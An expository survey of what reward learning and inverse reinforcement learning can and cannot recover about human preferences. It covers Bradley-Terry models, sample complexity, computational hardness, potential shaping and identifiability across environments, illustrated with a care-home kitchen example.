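# Information-theoretic and computational limits on learning what humans want

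## The learning problem and two meanings of "unconditional"

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system infers what a person wants from what that person does or says. Engineers find it hard to write down by hand everything that counts as good driving or a helpful answer, so they collect evidence such as demonstrations of a task, choices between two options, rankings and ratings. An algorithm then looks for a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each outcome or, where behaviour unfolds over time, to each state and action. The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage in the training of language models. Developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons of a model's answers and then adjust the model so that its answers score well.

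Evidence about what people want is always finite, and people answer inconsistently. *Information-theoretic limits* on what one can learn from this evidence apply even to a learner with unlimited computing power. *Computational limits* concern what an algorithm can do with the data in feasible time. Mathematicians can usually prove an information-theoretic limit outright once they fix their assumptions about the person and the data, but computational limits nearly always rest on an unproved conjecture or cover only a restricted class of algorithms.

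### The parts of a learning problem

Suppose the kitchen staff at a care home want to know whether a resident prefers soup or fish on Fridays, and they find out by asking her each week which she would like.

The kitchen starts with a *candidate set*, the reward functions it considers possible. Suppose there are two. In one, soup is worth one unit more to her than fish, and in the other, fish is worth one unit more than soup. The kitchen also needs a *human model*, an assumed rule that gives each candidate a probability distribution over the answers a learner sees. (Some authors call this a rationality model or, for behaviour that unfolds over time, a *planner*, which maps reward functions to policies, which are rules for acting in each situation.) Through a *feedback channel*, here pairwise comparisons, the kitchen then receives n observations from the distribution that belongs to the true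 reward function. A learner is any procedure that takes those observations and returns a reward function or a decision that depends on one. The problem also needs a measure of error, such as the chance of serving the wrong dish.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes this structure with two functions. The function f maps a reward function to the data it would generate, which is a probability distribution when answers are noisy. The function g maps a reward function to whatever someone will compute from it, such as the best course of action. With unlimited data, a learner can narrow the candidates down to those with the same f as the true reward function, but no further. So the data are enough to determine g if and only if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g.

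This makes the purpose part of the problem from the start. A reward function that assigns 5 to soup and 3 to fish differs from one that assigns 105 and 103, but soup is the better choice under both, so a kitchen loses nothing by confusing them.

### From rewards to answers

Most work in the field treats people as noisily rational. They tend to choose what they value more, and they slip more often when the options are close. In the Boltzmann version of this idea, a person with reward function r picks option c from a set of options with probability

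P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the best option. With only two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β r(A)) leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the resident values soup one unit above fish and β is 1, she asks for soup about 73% of the time. She asks for it 88% of the time if the gap is two units, and 52.5% of the time, which is close to chance, if the gap is a tenth of a unit.

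*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one derivation of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose we know only that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best available. Of all the choice distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, so it adds the least further structure. A wider margin corresponds to a smaller β. This derivation supports using the formula as a default when we know nothing else about how a person chooses, but it leaves open whether anyone actually chooses this way.

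Jeon and colleagues use the formula for many kinds of feedback besides comparisons by changing the set of options. Someone who demonstrates a task implicitly chooses from all the ways she could have performed it, and someone who switches a robot off chooses between doing that and doing nothing. They point out that nobody observes an implicit set of options, so the learner may assume the wrong one and draw the wrong conclusion from a choice it recorded correctly.

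Setting β to 1 in the two-option formula gives the *Bradley-Terry model*, the standard model of human preferences in RLHF, in which the log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference of their rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual way to fit it, maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward function that makes the preferences recorded in n comparisons most probable. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each answer, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

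Rearranging the formula shows what comparisons can reveal under this model:

log [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = β(r(A) − r(B)).

The left side is a frequency that a learner with enough data can measure. The right side depends on the rewards only through their difference, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. For language models, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the constant may vary from prompt to prompt, since annotators compare only answers to the same prompt. The right side also contains β and the rewards only as a product. A person with strong wants who chooses carelessly can therefore produce the same data as a person with mild wants who chooses carefully, so a learner that does not know β cannot recover the scale of the reward.

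### Growth rates and feasible time

Theorists describe the difficulty of a task by how the resources it requires grow with the size of the problem. Let d be the number of items a person might compare. An algorithm that checks every pair of items takes on the order of d² steps, and one that checks every subset takes 2^d. When d is 100, checking the pairs takes about ten thousand steps, or ten microseconds on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. Checking the subsets takes about 1.3 × 10^30 steps, or forty trillion years on the same machine.

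An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes on a problem of size d is at most some fixed power of d. By convention, "fast" and "efficient" mean polynomial time. The convention is rough, because an algorithm that takes d^20 steps counts as efficient but is too slow to be useful. But it separates running times like d² from those like 2^d, and it does not depend on the type of computer.

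The notation O(d²) means at most a constant times d², once d is large; Ω(d²) means at least a constant times d²; Θ(d²) means both. The same notation describes how much data a task needs. If reaching error ε takes Θ(d/ε²) answers, doubling the number of items roughly doubles the number of answers needed, while halving the permitted error roughly quadruples it. The hidden constant can be large, so a growth rate is more useful for predicting how a problem scales than for estimating how many answers a particular survey will need.

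### Four kinds of limit, and what would overcome each

A reward function is *identifiable* if the full distribution of the data determines it, so that unlimited data would reveal it. If two candidates generate the same distribution, identifiability fails, and more data of the same kind or a faster computer won't help. A different kind of data or a further assumption can. For example, two reward functions may lead an expert to behave identically but to rank some pair of courses of action differently. In Skalse and colleagues' framework, comparisons can then distinguish the two, while demonstrations cannot. An assumption can also help by ruling out one of the candidates, but it adds no information to the data, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption.

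If the reward is identifiable, we can ask how much data is needed to learn it. *Sample complexity* is the smallest number of observations with which some learner, however slow, reaches a given accuracy; Chen and colleagues add that it must do so with high probability. In the kitchen example, with a gap of one unit, β equal to 1 and independent answers, no procedure is more accurate than taking the majority answer. The majority is wrong 6.5% of the time after nine answers and 4.8% of the time after eleven, so the sample complexity for a 5% risk of error is eleven.

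Proofs that a learner needs some minimum amount of data often follow the pattern of this example. The mathematician picks two candidates that differ by more than the permitted error but give each answer almost the same probability. If n answers are not enough to tell the two candidates apart, every learner fails on at least one of them. When the answer probabilities differ by δ, telling the candidates apart takes on the order of 1/δ² answers. The related *minimax rate* is how fast the worst-case error of the best possible learner falls as data grow. More observations overcome such a limit, and so do better-chosen questions, because δ is large when the candidates disagree sharply on a question.

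A learning problem can also be *computationally hard*, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can extract the answer even when the data contain more than enough information to determine it. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) cites an extreme case that Valiant noticed in 1984. Cryptographers believe they can build functions that are easy to compute but that no fast algorithm can distinguish from random ones. If they are right, no fast algorithm can learn to predict such a function, however many examples it is given.

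The "if" is hard to remove because a proof that no fast algorithm exists for problems of this type would settle whether P equals NP, as *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) explains. P equals NP if a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, and whether this is true has been an open question for half a century. Blanc and colleagues cite a matching result from learning theory, due to Pitt and Valiant. If a randomised variant of "P equals NP" were true, fast algorithms could learn nearly every commonly studied class of functions from close to the minimum amount of data. Hardness theorems are therefore *conditional results*, which depend on an unproved conjecture, unless they restrict the algorithms they cover.

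More computing power or a better algorithm would overcome computational hardness, though more computing power helps less than one might hope. If the running time doubles with every added item, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. A conditional theorem rules out a better algorithm if its conjecture is true. Without such a theorem, the slowness of known methods shows only that nobody has found a fast one. Jeon and colleagues remark that exact Bayesian inference over reward functions is often intractable, and that practitioners approximate it or settle for the maximum-likelihood estimate. This remark describes current practice and doesn't prove any limit on what algorithms could do.

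A *statistical-computational gap* is a range of problems in which the data suffice for a learner with unlimited computing power but no known fast algorithm succeeds. Wein describes three regimes that a task passes through as the data become more plentiful or less noisy. The task is first impossible, then possible but apparently hard, and finally easy, meaning that a fast algorithm exists. The standard example of the middle regime is searching for a fully connected group of points hidden in a random network. Proofs establish that the task is impossible in the first regime and easy in the last. The belief that it is hard in the middle regime usually rests on indirect evidence and a long failure to find a fast algorithm.

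### Data in place of computing

Within a gap between information-theoretic and computational limits, collecting more data than the task strictly requires can sometimes reduce the computation needed.

Blanc and colleagues construct a class of functions that shows the mechanism clearly. Each function has a logical puzzle attached to it, and every informative example contains the whole puzzle and one digit of an encoded solution. A learner with unlimited time needs only a handful of examples, because it can read the puzzle from the first informative one and try every possible solution. A fast learner cannot solve the puzzle, but with a number of examples proportional to the puzzle's size, it can copy most of the encoded solution and reconstruct the rest. If P differs from NP, any algorithm that sees only on the order of log d examples, for a puzzle with d unknowns, must take more than polynomial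 time. With on the order of d examples, an algorithm can finish in time proportional to d.

The construction shows that the exchange is possible in principle, but not that it matters for preferences, because what people want doesn't come with a logical puzzle attached. *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) studies a problem closer to learning preferences. There are d items, each with an unknown weight. Every question mentions a few of the items, each with a plus or a minus sign, and the learner predicts a yes or no from the sign of the weighted sum. A pairwise comparison is a question about two items, the first with a plus and the second with a minus, so the sum is positive if the first item has the greater weight.

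With two items per question, an unlimited learner needs Θ(d/ε²) answers to come within ε of the best achievable error rate, and a fast algorithm needs only about log³ d times as many. With three items per question, such as whether the resident would accept a given three-course menu, the unlimited learner still needs order d/ε² answers, but the fast algorithm in the paper uses roughly d²/ε². If a conjecture about random logical formulas holds, no fast algorithm can succeed with order d/ε². With around d³/ε² answers, the learner can simply tally the majority answer to each possible question without searching for the weights.

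Surplus data do not always make fast learning possible. No fast algorithm can learn Valiant's cryptographic functions, however many examples it sees. Surplus data help only if a large sample makes explicit what is implicit in a small one.

### Two meanings of "unconditional"

A limit can be called "unconditional" in two senses, and a theorem can satisfy either one without the other. Complexity theorists use the word when a proof relies on no unproved conjecture about computation. A reader who wants to know whether machines can ever learn what people want is likely to think it means that the limit holds whatever people are like, with no assumption about how their wants lead to their answers.

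The kitchen's figure of eleven answers is conjecture-free because it follows from elementary probability, and it applies to every learner, including one with unlimited computing power. But it depends entirely on assuming that the resident's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, that they are independent from week to week, and that her preference is worth exactly one unit.

A more ambitious theorem shows the same combination. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) studies what a language model can gain from comparisons alone. It treats a pretrained model as a fixed set of skills and a rule that routes each query to one of them; further training changes only the routing. A labeller says which of two skills produced the better response to a query. The data are unlimited, the labeller never errs, and the learner can ask about any query and has unlimited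 computing time. Even so, for every pretrained model and every training algorithm, there is some utility function (called a reward function in this report) on which the trained model falls short of the best attainable one by a factor of order √m, where m is the number of skills. This is because a comparison does not show how much better the winner is. A skill that comes a close second on every query may be the best one to use throughout, but rankings alone cannot distinguish it from a skill that comes a distant second.

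The proof uses no conjecture about computation, but it depends heavily on assumptions about the human. One is that the labeller never errs. In one respect this puts the learner at a disadvantage, although Zhao and colleagues present it as an idealisation in the learner's favour, which would make the result even stronger for real, fallible labellers. A labeller who never errs reveals only the order of two responses. One who errs exactly as the Boltzmann formula prescribes, with β known, also reveals the size of the difference, because the log-odds of her answers are proportional to it. If the learner asks her each question often enough, the obstacle disappears. However, Zhao and colleagues prove that the obstacle survives one kind of noise, a Bradley-Terry model with linear scores, so whether noise removes it depends on the kind of noise, which is an assumption about people.

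The hardness result for three items, by Daniely and colleagues, has the reverse combination. It makes no assumption about how the human produces answers, so they need not come from any set of weights, but it depends on a conjecture about random formulas. It also depends on requiring the learner to do nearly as well as the best weighted-sum rule on every possible distribution of questions and answers. The difficult distributions in the proof encode logical formulas and need not resemble anyone's food preferences.

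### Six things a limit may depend on

Calling a limit "unconditional" therefore leaves too much unspecified. The limit may still depend on the candidate set, the human model, the feedback channel, the measure of success, whether the claim concerns the worst case or a typical one, and the class of algorithms it covers. In the kitchen example, fewer than eleven answers leave more than a 5% risk of serving the wrong dish. This limit is simple enough that we can vary these dependencies one at a time.

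If the candidate set is enlarged to include a resident who prefers soup by only a tenth of a unit, the number of answers needed rises from eleven to about 1,080. If it includes arbitrarily small preferences, no finite number is enough. The number rises because the kitchen starts with weaker assumptions about what the resident might be like, even though the resident herself hasn't changed.

Errors in the human model can do more damage. Suppose the resident may be polite, asking more often for the dish she likes less so as to leave the better one for others. A polite resident who prefers fish then gives the same answers, with the same frequencies, as a straightforward one who prefers soup. This is the simplest case of the difficulty of separating wants from biases when the learner knows neither. If the kitchen wrongly rules out politeness, its model is *misspecified*, meaning that it assumes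 a human model the resident does not follow, and more data make it surer of the wrong dish. Getting β wrong is a milder error. Suppose eight answers out of eleven favour soup. Starting from even odds, a kitchen that takes β to be 1 should give odds of about 148 to 1 that she prefers soup, while one that takes β to be 2 should give odds of about 22,000 to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found, through theory and experiments, that overestimating β is particularly harmful when inferring rewards. It also found that inferring β from the data avoids this harm.

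The feedback channel can limit what the kitchen learns even if the resident answers without error. Suppose curry is added to the menu, and her comparisons show that she likes soup best, then fish, then curry. The kitchen must choose between serving fish every Friday and alternating soup and curry. If soup is worth 1 to her and curry 0, alternating them averages 0.5, while fish may be worth 0.9 or 0.1. Her ranking is the same in both cases, so no number of error-free comparisons between dishes can show which plan is better for her. A numerical rating of each dish would show this, provided she used the scale consistently. Zhao and colleagues make the corresponding point about their theorem, noting that standard reinforcement learning reaches the best attainable model in the limit if it is given observations of the utilities themselves, even noisy ones.

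What the kitchen must learn depends on how it measures success. If it had needed only her favourite dish, the ranking would have been enough. The measure can also turn an infinite requirement into a finite one. If the candidate set includes arbitrarily small preferences, identifying the dish she prefers takes an unbounded number of answers. But if the kitchen measures success by the enjoyment she loses, and tolerates a loss of a twentieth of a unit, mistakes about preferences smaller than that don't count, and a finite number of answers is enough.

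The figure of 1,080 answers is a worst-case guarantee, set by the hardest resident in the candidate set. If nearly everyone in the home has a preference of a full unit or more, the kitchen can be right about 95% of residents by asking each of them far fewer questions. The difference between worst and typical cases is even greater in computational problems. Wein points out that finding the largest fully connected group in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, but fast algorithms can find a sufficiently large group hidden in a random network. He adds that theorists do not yet have the tools to prove such random problems hard by assuming only that P differs from NP. Blanc and colleagues do rely on a standard assumption of that kind, but their results are for a class of functions they built for the purpose.

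With two dishes, the choice of algorithm doesn't matter, because a tally is both the fastest method and the best. With forty dishes there are about 8 × 10^47 possible rankings, and a learner that tests them one by one will never finish. Logistic regression on the comparisons avoids this enumeration, so a limit proved only for learners that enumerate rankings would not apply to a kitchen that used it. Published limits for restricted classes of algorithms cover much stronger methods than enumeration. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise*, study a learner that must recover a weighted-sum rule from yes-or-no answers, a fixed proportion of which have been flipped at random. They assume that no case lies too close to the boundary between yes and no. The number of answers needed by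 a learner with unlimited computation grows roughly as 1/ε, where ε is the permitted excess error, whereas their own fast algorithm needs a number that grows as 1/ε². They prove that for small ε this quadratic growth is unavoidable for fast statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over many answers. The proof doesn't rely on any conjecture, but it leaves open whether a fast algorithm that uses individual answers could need fewer of them.

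## What choices reveal when the human model is known

Even if the kitchen knows the exact rule that turns the resident's wants into answers and can observe her indefinitely, parts of her reward function stay hidden. Some parts could never affect anything she does. Others are hidden only because of the circumstances in which the kitchen observes her, and they matter once those circumstances change.

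### Choices between two options

Comparisons reveal only the product of β and the difference in reward. A resident with β = 1 who values soup one unit more than fish and a resident with β = 2 who values it half a unit more will both choose soup 73% of the time. The kitchen cannot tell them apart, however many Fridays it offers the choice.

This is harmless when the kitchen plans dinner for either resident alone, because soup is the better dish for both. It matters when the kitchen weighs one resident's preferences against the other's. Suppose the second resident instead prefers fish by half a unit, and the kitchen can cook only one dish for both. Soup then gives the greater total, because the first resident gains 1 unit and the second loses 0.5. But the first resident answers soup 73% of the time and the second answers fish 73% of the time, so their answers give the kitchen no reason to choose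 soup.

A learner that knows β can recover the size of the difference. It can also fix the zero point if it can ask the person to choose between an event and nothing happening, which counts as zero, as Skalse and colleagues do in one of their proofs. The event's reward is then the log-odds of choosing it, divided by β. If β is 1 and the resident chooses soup over no dinner 88% of the time, soup has a reward of about 2.

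### Behaviour over time

The standard model of behaviour over time is the *Markov decision process*, in which a person moves among states by taking actions. Each action brings a reward and sets the probability of each possible next state. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to recover the reward function from the person's policy.

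Ng and Russell worked out in 2000 which reward functions fit a person who never errs. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, P_π the matrix of transition probabilities under the person's policy, and P_a the matrix if she took action a everywhere. The policy is optimal for R if and only if

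(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Multiplying the rewards by the inverse matrix gives the discounted total she can expect from each state. The inequality therefore means that, in every state, her usual action leads on average to a next state at least as good as any other action would.

Setting R to zero always satisfies these inequalities, because every action is then equally good, including the resident's. Where rewards can depend on actions, another degenerate solution assigns 1 to whatever she does in each state and 0 to everything else. Ng and Russell responded with a rule of thumb that favours reward functions under which the observed action beats the alternatives by a wide margin and few states carry any reward. The rule produces an answer, but her behaviour gives no grounds for preferring it to the others that fit.

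As with comparisons, a person who errs in a known way reveals more than one who never errs. Her behaviour can even rule out indifference, since a Boltzmann chooser with a constant reward would act at random. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains hidden. Their person follows the Boltzmann formula in every state, and the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. (They derive this from someone who maximises reward plus a bonus for varying her actions.) Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function then produces the observed policy π and makes v the value of each state:

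r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The policy is consistent with any v, so it is not enough to distinguish what she enjoys now from what she expects to enjoy later. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward function has nk unknown values. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n values remain undetermined.

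Changing v changes the reward by *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Potential shaping gives each state a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. The additions cancel along a path because the person gains a state's potential on entering it and loses it on leaving.

Suppose the resident takes an afternoon walk with three states: her room, the corridor and the garden, where the walk ends. She can stay in her room or set out into the corridor, and from the corridor she can go on to the garden or turn back. Let γ be 0.9. Two reward functions fit her behaviour equally well:

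| Move | Garden-lover | Corridor-lover |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the room | 0 | 0 |
| Room to corridor | 0 | 9 |
| Corridor to garden | 10 | 0 |
| Corridor back to room | 0 | −10 |

Giving the corridor a potential of 10 and the other two states a potential of 0 turns the garden-lover's rewards into the corridor-lover's. The garden-lover walks to reach the garden, while the corridor-lover likes leaving her room, hates turning back and doesn't care about the garden. Yet the whole walk is worth 9 to both, since 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the garden-lover and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 for the corridor-lover. Going out and coming straight back is worth 0 to both, because the garden-lover gets no reward on either step and the corridor-lover gets 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The difference in value between any two options from the same state is the same for both residents, so they behave identically and slip equally often.

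Adding a constant to every reward is shaping with a constant potential, and it doesn't change behaviour if the activity never ends. If the activity can end, as the walk can, an extra unit of reward for every step would give the resident a reason to take longer.

Cao and colleagues prove that, when rewards depend on the state and the action, the behaviour of such a person in one environment determines her reward up to shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. In that setting, the reward can also vary freely on events that have probability zero under her policy.

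### Observing the person in other environments

Amin and Singh divide these ambiguities by whether observing the same person in a different environment could resolve them, where the environment is everything in the decision process except the reward. An ambiguity is *representational* if no environment could resolve it. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states give the same optimal policies in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two lists differ only in their units and zero point. An ambiguity is *experimental* if the observed environment doesn't distinguish two reward functions but another environment would.

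In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that square y is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through y whenever it lies on a shortest route to x. Moving the walls distinguishes the two explanations. In one rearranged maze, the agent's route shows that y has value. In another, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four.

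An experimenter who could change the world freely would need few environments to learn how an agent values each state. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between many pairs of states at once, halving the candidates each time until they find the best and worst states. In each other state, they then offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjusting α until the agent is indifferent places that state on the scale between worst and best. For d states and a permitted error ε, the number of environments grows as log(d/ε). With 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 are needed: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to adjust the gambles. The method assumes that the experimenter sees the agent's complete, error-free policy in every round.

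With less freedom, the gains are smaller but still substantial. Amin and Singh simulated agents in ten-by-ten mazes with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They tried many pairings of a single maze with a selection rule, and even the best pairing's estimate was off by more than 5 on its worst square. They also proved that an experimenter who always picks the available maze guaranteed to rule out the most candidates needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy. A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), aims for generalisation to new tasks.

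Most learners cannot design environments and must use existing ones. Cao and colleagues show that two can be enough if the person is noisily rational. Suppose the learner knows β and observes the person acting on the same reward function in two environments, which may differ in their transition probabilities, discount factors or both. Each policy yields an expression for the reward with its own unknown state values, v. Setting the two expressions equal gives a system of linear equations in the two sets of state values. If the only freedom left in the solution is a constant, the data determine the reward up to a constant. The known β fixes the scale, as it does with single choices, whereas Amin and Singh could recover the reward only up to a constant and a scale because their agent never errs.

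The walk shows why a second discount factor helps. With γ = 0.5, the walk from room to garden is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the garden-lover and still 9 to the corridor-lover. The additions no longer cancel, so the two residents now make their choices with different frequencies. But it is hard to find a person whose discount factor changes by a known amount while her wants stay the same, or two people who share a reward function but differ in patience.

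Cao and colleagues did not check whether their condition held in their experiments. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the condition into a computable test. With n states, the matrix of the linear system must have rank 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required. The rank was also high enough on a 100-cell grid, both when the two environments differed only in how often a move went astray and when they differed only in the discount factor. The test can mislead when the learner has only estimates of the transition probabilities, because small errors can change a matrix's rank, so Rolland and colleagues add a version with a safety margin.

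Observing a person act under a deadline can substitute for observing her in a second environment. On the last step, she weighs immediate rewards and whatever she will receive at the end. With more steps left, she also weighs the later rewards each action might lead to. Cao and colleagues credit Kim and colleagues (2021) with a theorem for deterministic environments and extend it to stochastic ones. If the reward function stays the same over time and the learner knows the terminal reward, the learner can recover the reward function up to a constant from one environment. The person must be able to reach every state, and different sequences of actions must divide her time among the states in sufficiently different ways. In a deterministic environment, it is enough that she can stay put at the start and that the deadline is at least one step longer than the journey to the farthest state.

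This method fails if she must alternate between two groups of states, because raising the rewards in one group and lowering those in the other by a matching amount leaves her behaviour unchanged. It also fails if the reward itself may vary from one step to the next. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the candidates in that case with assumptions about sparsity and rank, which favour reward functions with a simple structure. It reports that the resulting rewards are easier to interpret and transfer better in several grid worlds. For a person, the quality of the result would depend on whether her wants have such a structure.

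Some ambiguities remain however many environments the person is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward stays unidentifiable whenever the state includes a variable, such as the weather, that evolves unaffected by the person's actions or by anything else in the state. The resident may love sunny days for their own sake or be indifferent to them, but she can't change the weather, so this part of her reward adds the same amount to every plan. Her behaviour will show whether she prefers the garden to the lounge on a sunny day, but not how much better off she is because the day is sunny.

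### The same limit in economics

Economists reached a parallel result in *dynamic discrete choice*, which infers preferences from sequences of decisions such as accepting a job or replacing a machine. In their models, the person makes no mistakes and always chooses the best option, taking into account a random component of her payoff in each period that she can see and the economist cannot.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that this model and the noisy one coincide when the random components follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, with a suitable mean and scale. Both then predict the same probability for every sequence of states and actions. A resident who sometimes picks fish by mistake and one who sometimes really wants fish leave the same record of choices, even though a cook who wants to please them should respond differently to the two.

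Kang attributes the central identification theorem to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), and cites Rust (1994) among the sources for the standard approach. The economist has to fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks and the utility of one "anchor" action in every state, and can then work out all the other utilities in three steps:

1. The log of the ratio between the frequency of an action and that of the anchor gives the difference in their total values, immediate and future.
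2. Because the anchor's immediate utility is known, the total values of the states must satisfy a set of equations that involve only the anchor's frequency and where it leads. With γ below 1, these equations have exactly one solution.
3. Subtracting the discounted future from the total value of each action leaves its immediate utility.

In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, whose cost comes from outside the behavioural data.

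Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because, for any behaviour the model can produce, some reward function with the chosen anchor values fits it. That is right for the environment that supplied the data but can fail in a different one. Suppose the economist sets the utility of staying in the room and of turning back to zero. The three steps then return the garden-lover's rewards, even if the resident is a corridor-lover. Now suppose staff begin to stop her at the bedroom door every time she sets out. If the corridor-lover's 9 units come from the act of setting out, then with β = 1 she will keep trying more than 99.9% of the time, but the economist predicts that she will try half the time. In the new environment, the choice of anchor is a factual claim about the resident that the original data cannot test.

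Machine-learning researchers have tried to avoid the anchor by assuming that rewards depend only on the state. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2017, aims to separate a transferable reward of this kind from the shaping term. Kang finds that the separation works only if three further conditions hold. Each action must have a deterministic outcome, the states must be suitably connected and covered by the data, and training must reach its exact optimum.

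### Which ambiguities matter in a new environment

In Skalse and colleagues' framework, an ambiguity matters only if it can change what someone computes from the reward. Much of the ambiguity that behaviour leaves is harmless in this sense, as long as nothing else changes. A garden-lover and a corridor-lover have the same best policy, so a helper who mistakes one for the other still plans the best walk. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations from a noisily rational person always determine the best policy for the environment in which she gave them.

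People often want to use a learned reward function in a new environment. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when economic policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour may mispredict their new behaviour. If two reward functions fit a person's behaviour equally well in one environment but call for different policies in another, her behaviour in the second would depend on which one she was acting on, so observing her there would show which is right.

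The representational ambiguities of scale and shift survive every change of environment, but they are harmless for planning one person's behaviour. (Scale is hidden only from a learner that does not know β.) A liking for sunshine also stays hidden, and is harmless until someone can affect how much sunshine the resident gets, for instance by offering a move to a sunnier town. The effect of shaping depends on what the reward attaches to. If the corridor-lover's 9 units come from reaching the corridor rather than from setting out, she gets nothing when staff stop her at the door, and both reward functions again lead to the same prediction. Shaping of this kind is harmless under any change in transition probabilities, provided the discount factor stays the same. For the same reason, observing her under such changes cannot remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues' two-environment theorem avoids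 this obstacle by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action.

A more serious ambiguity arises if rewards may depend on where an action leads. Suppose a minibus takes the resident to the lake or to a museum with equal probability, and her behaviour shows that the outing is worth 5 to her on average. The lake may be worth 10 and the museum 0, or the lake 0 and the museum 10, or the lake 1,000 and the museum −990. If a new driver goes to the lake nine times out of ten, the average value of the outing becomes 9, 1 or 801 respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's transition probabilities differ between two environments, a reward function that fits perfectly in the old one can give that action any average reward in the new one. The problem disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, but the learner has to assume that this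 is true of the person. Richer questions, such as asking her to compare the lake with the museum directly, can resolve the ambiguity with evidence.

Reliable transfer to a particular new environment requires much less than full identification. Rolland and colleagues show that data from two environments suffice for a third if and only if observing the person in the third would not narrow the candidate rewards any further, and they give a second rank test to check this. They applied it to a model of a firm that invests under productivity shocks it cannot control. The model had 400 states, so full identification required a rank of 799, but two versions with different shock sizes gave only 552. The data still passed the transfer test for a third version, whose shocks were at least fifteen times as large, and correctly predicted the firm's behaviour there. When the researchers also assumed that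 the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, the same data identified it exactly.

The choice of environment can matter more than the amount of data collected in it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same white and grey cells in different layouts. Even with unlimited feedback, one layout leaves a strictly larger set of possible rewards than the other. A learner taught only in the less informative layout can fail in the other, while one taught in the more informative layout recovers a reward that works in both. The paper attributes the difference to the trade-offs each layout permits. If every available route contains the same mix of white and grey cells, a person's choice of route doesn't show which colour she prefers.

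## When the human's rationality is unknown

The results so far assume that the learner knows the rule that turns a person's wants into behaviour. The kitchen isn't given this rule. The resident may choose carefully or carelessly, from politeness or from habit, so the kitchen must infer both what she wants and how she chooses from a single record of her choices.

### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make three assumptions. The learner knows the person's policy perfectly, so it can predict what she would do in every situation and would gain nothing from watching her longer. The planner, which turns her reward function into that policy, may be any map from reward functions to policies. The learner has no evidence except her behaviour. An explanation of her behaviour is then a pair, a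 planner and a reward function. The pair is *compatible* with her behaviour if the planner, applied to the reward function, gives her policy.

Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. They prove this by pairing any given reward function with a planner that returns the resident's actual policy whatever reward function it receives. This pair produces her policy, so it is compatible. Her behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions and few planners, only those that could not produce her policy from any reward function.

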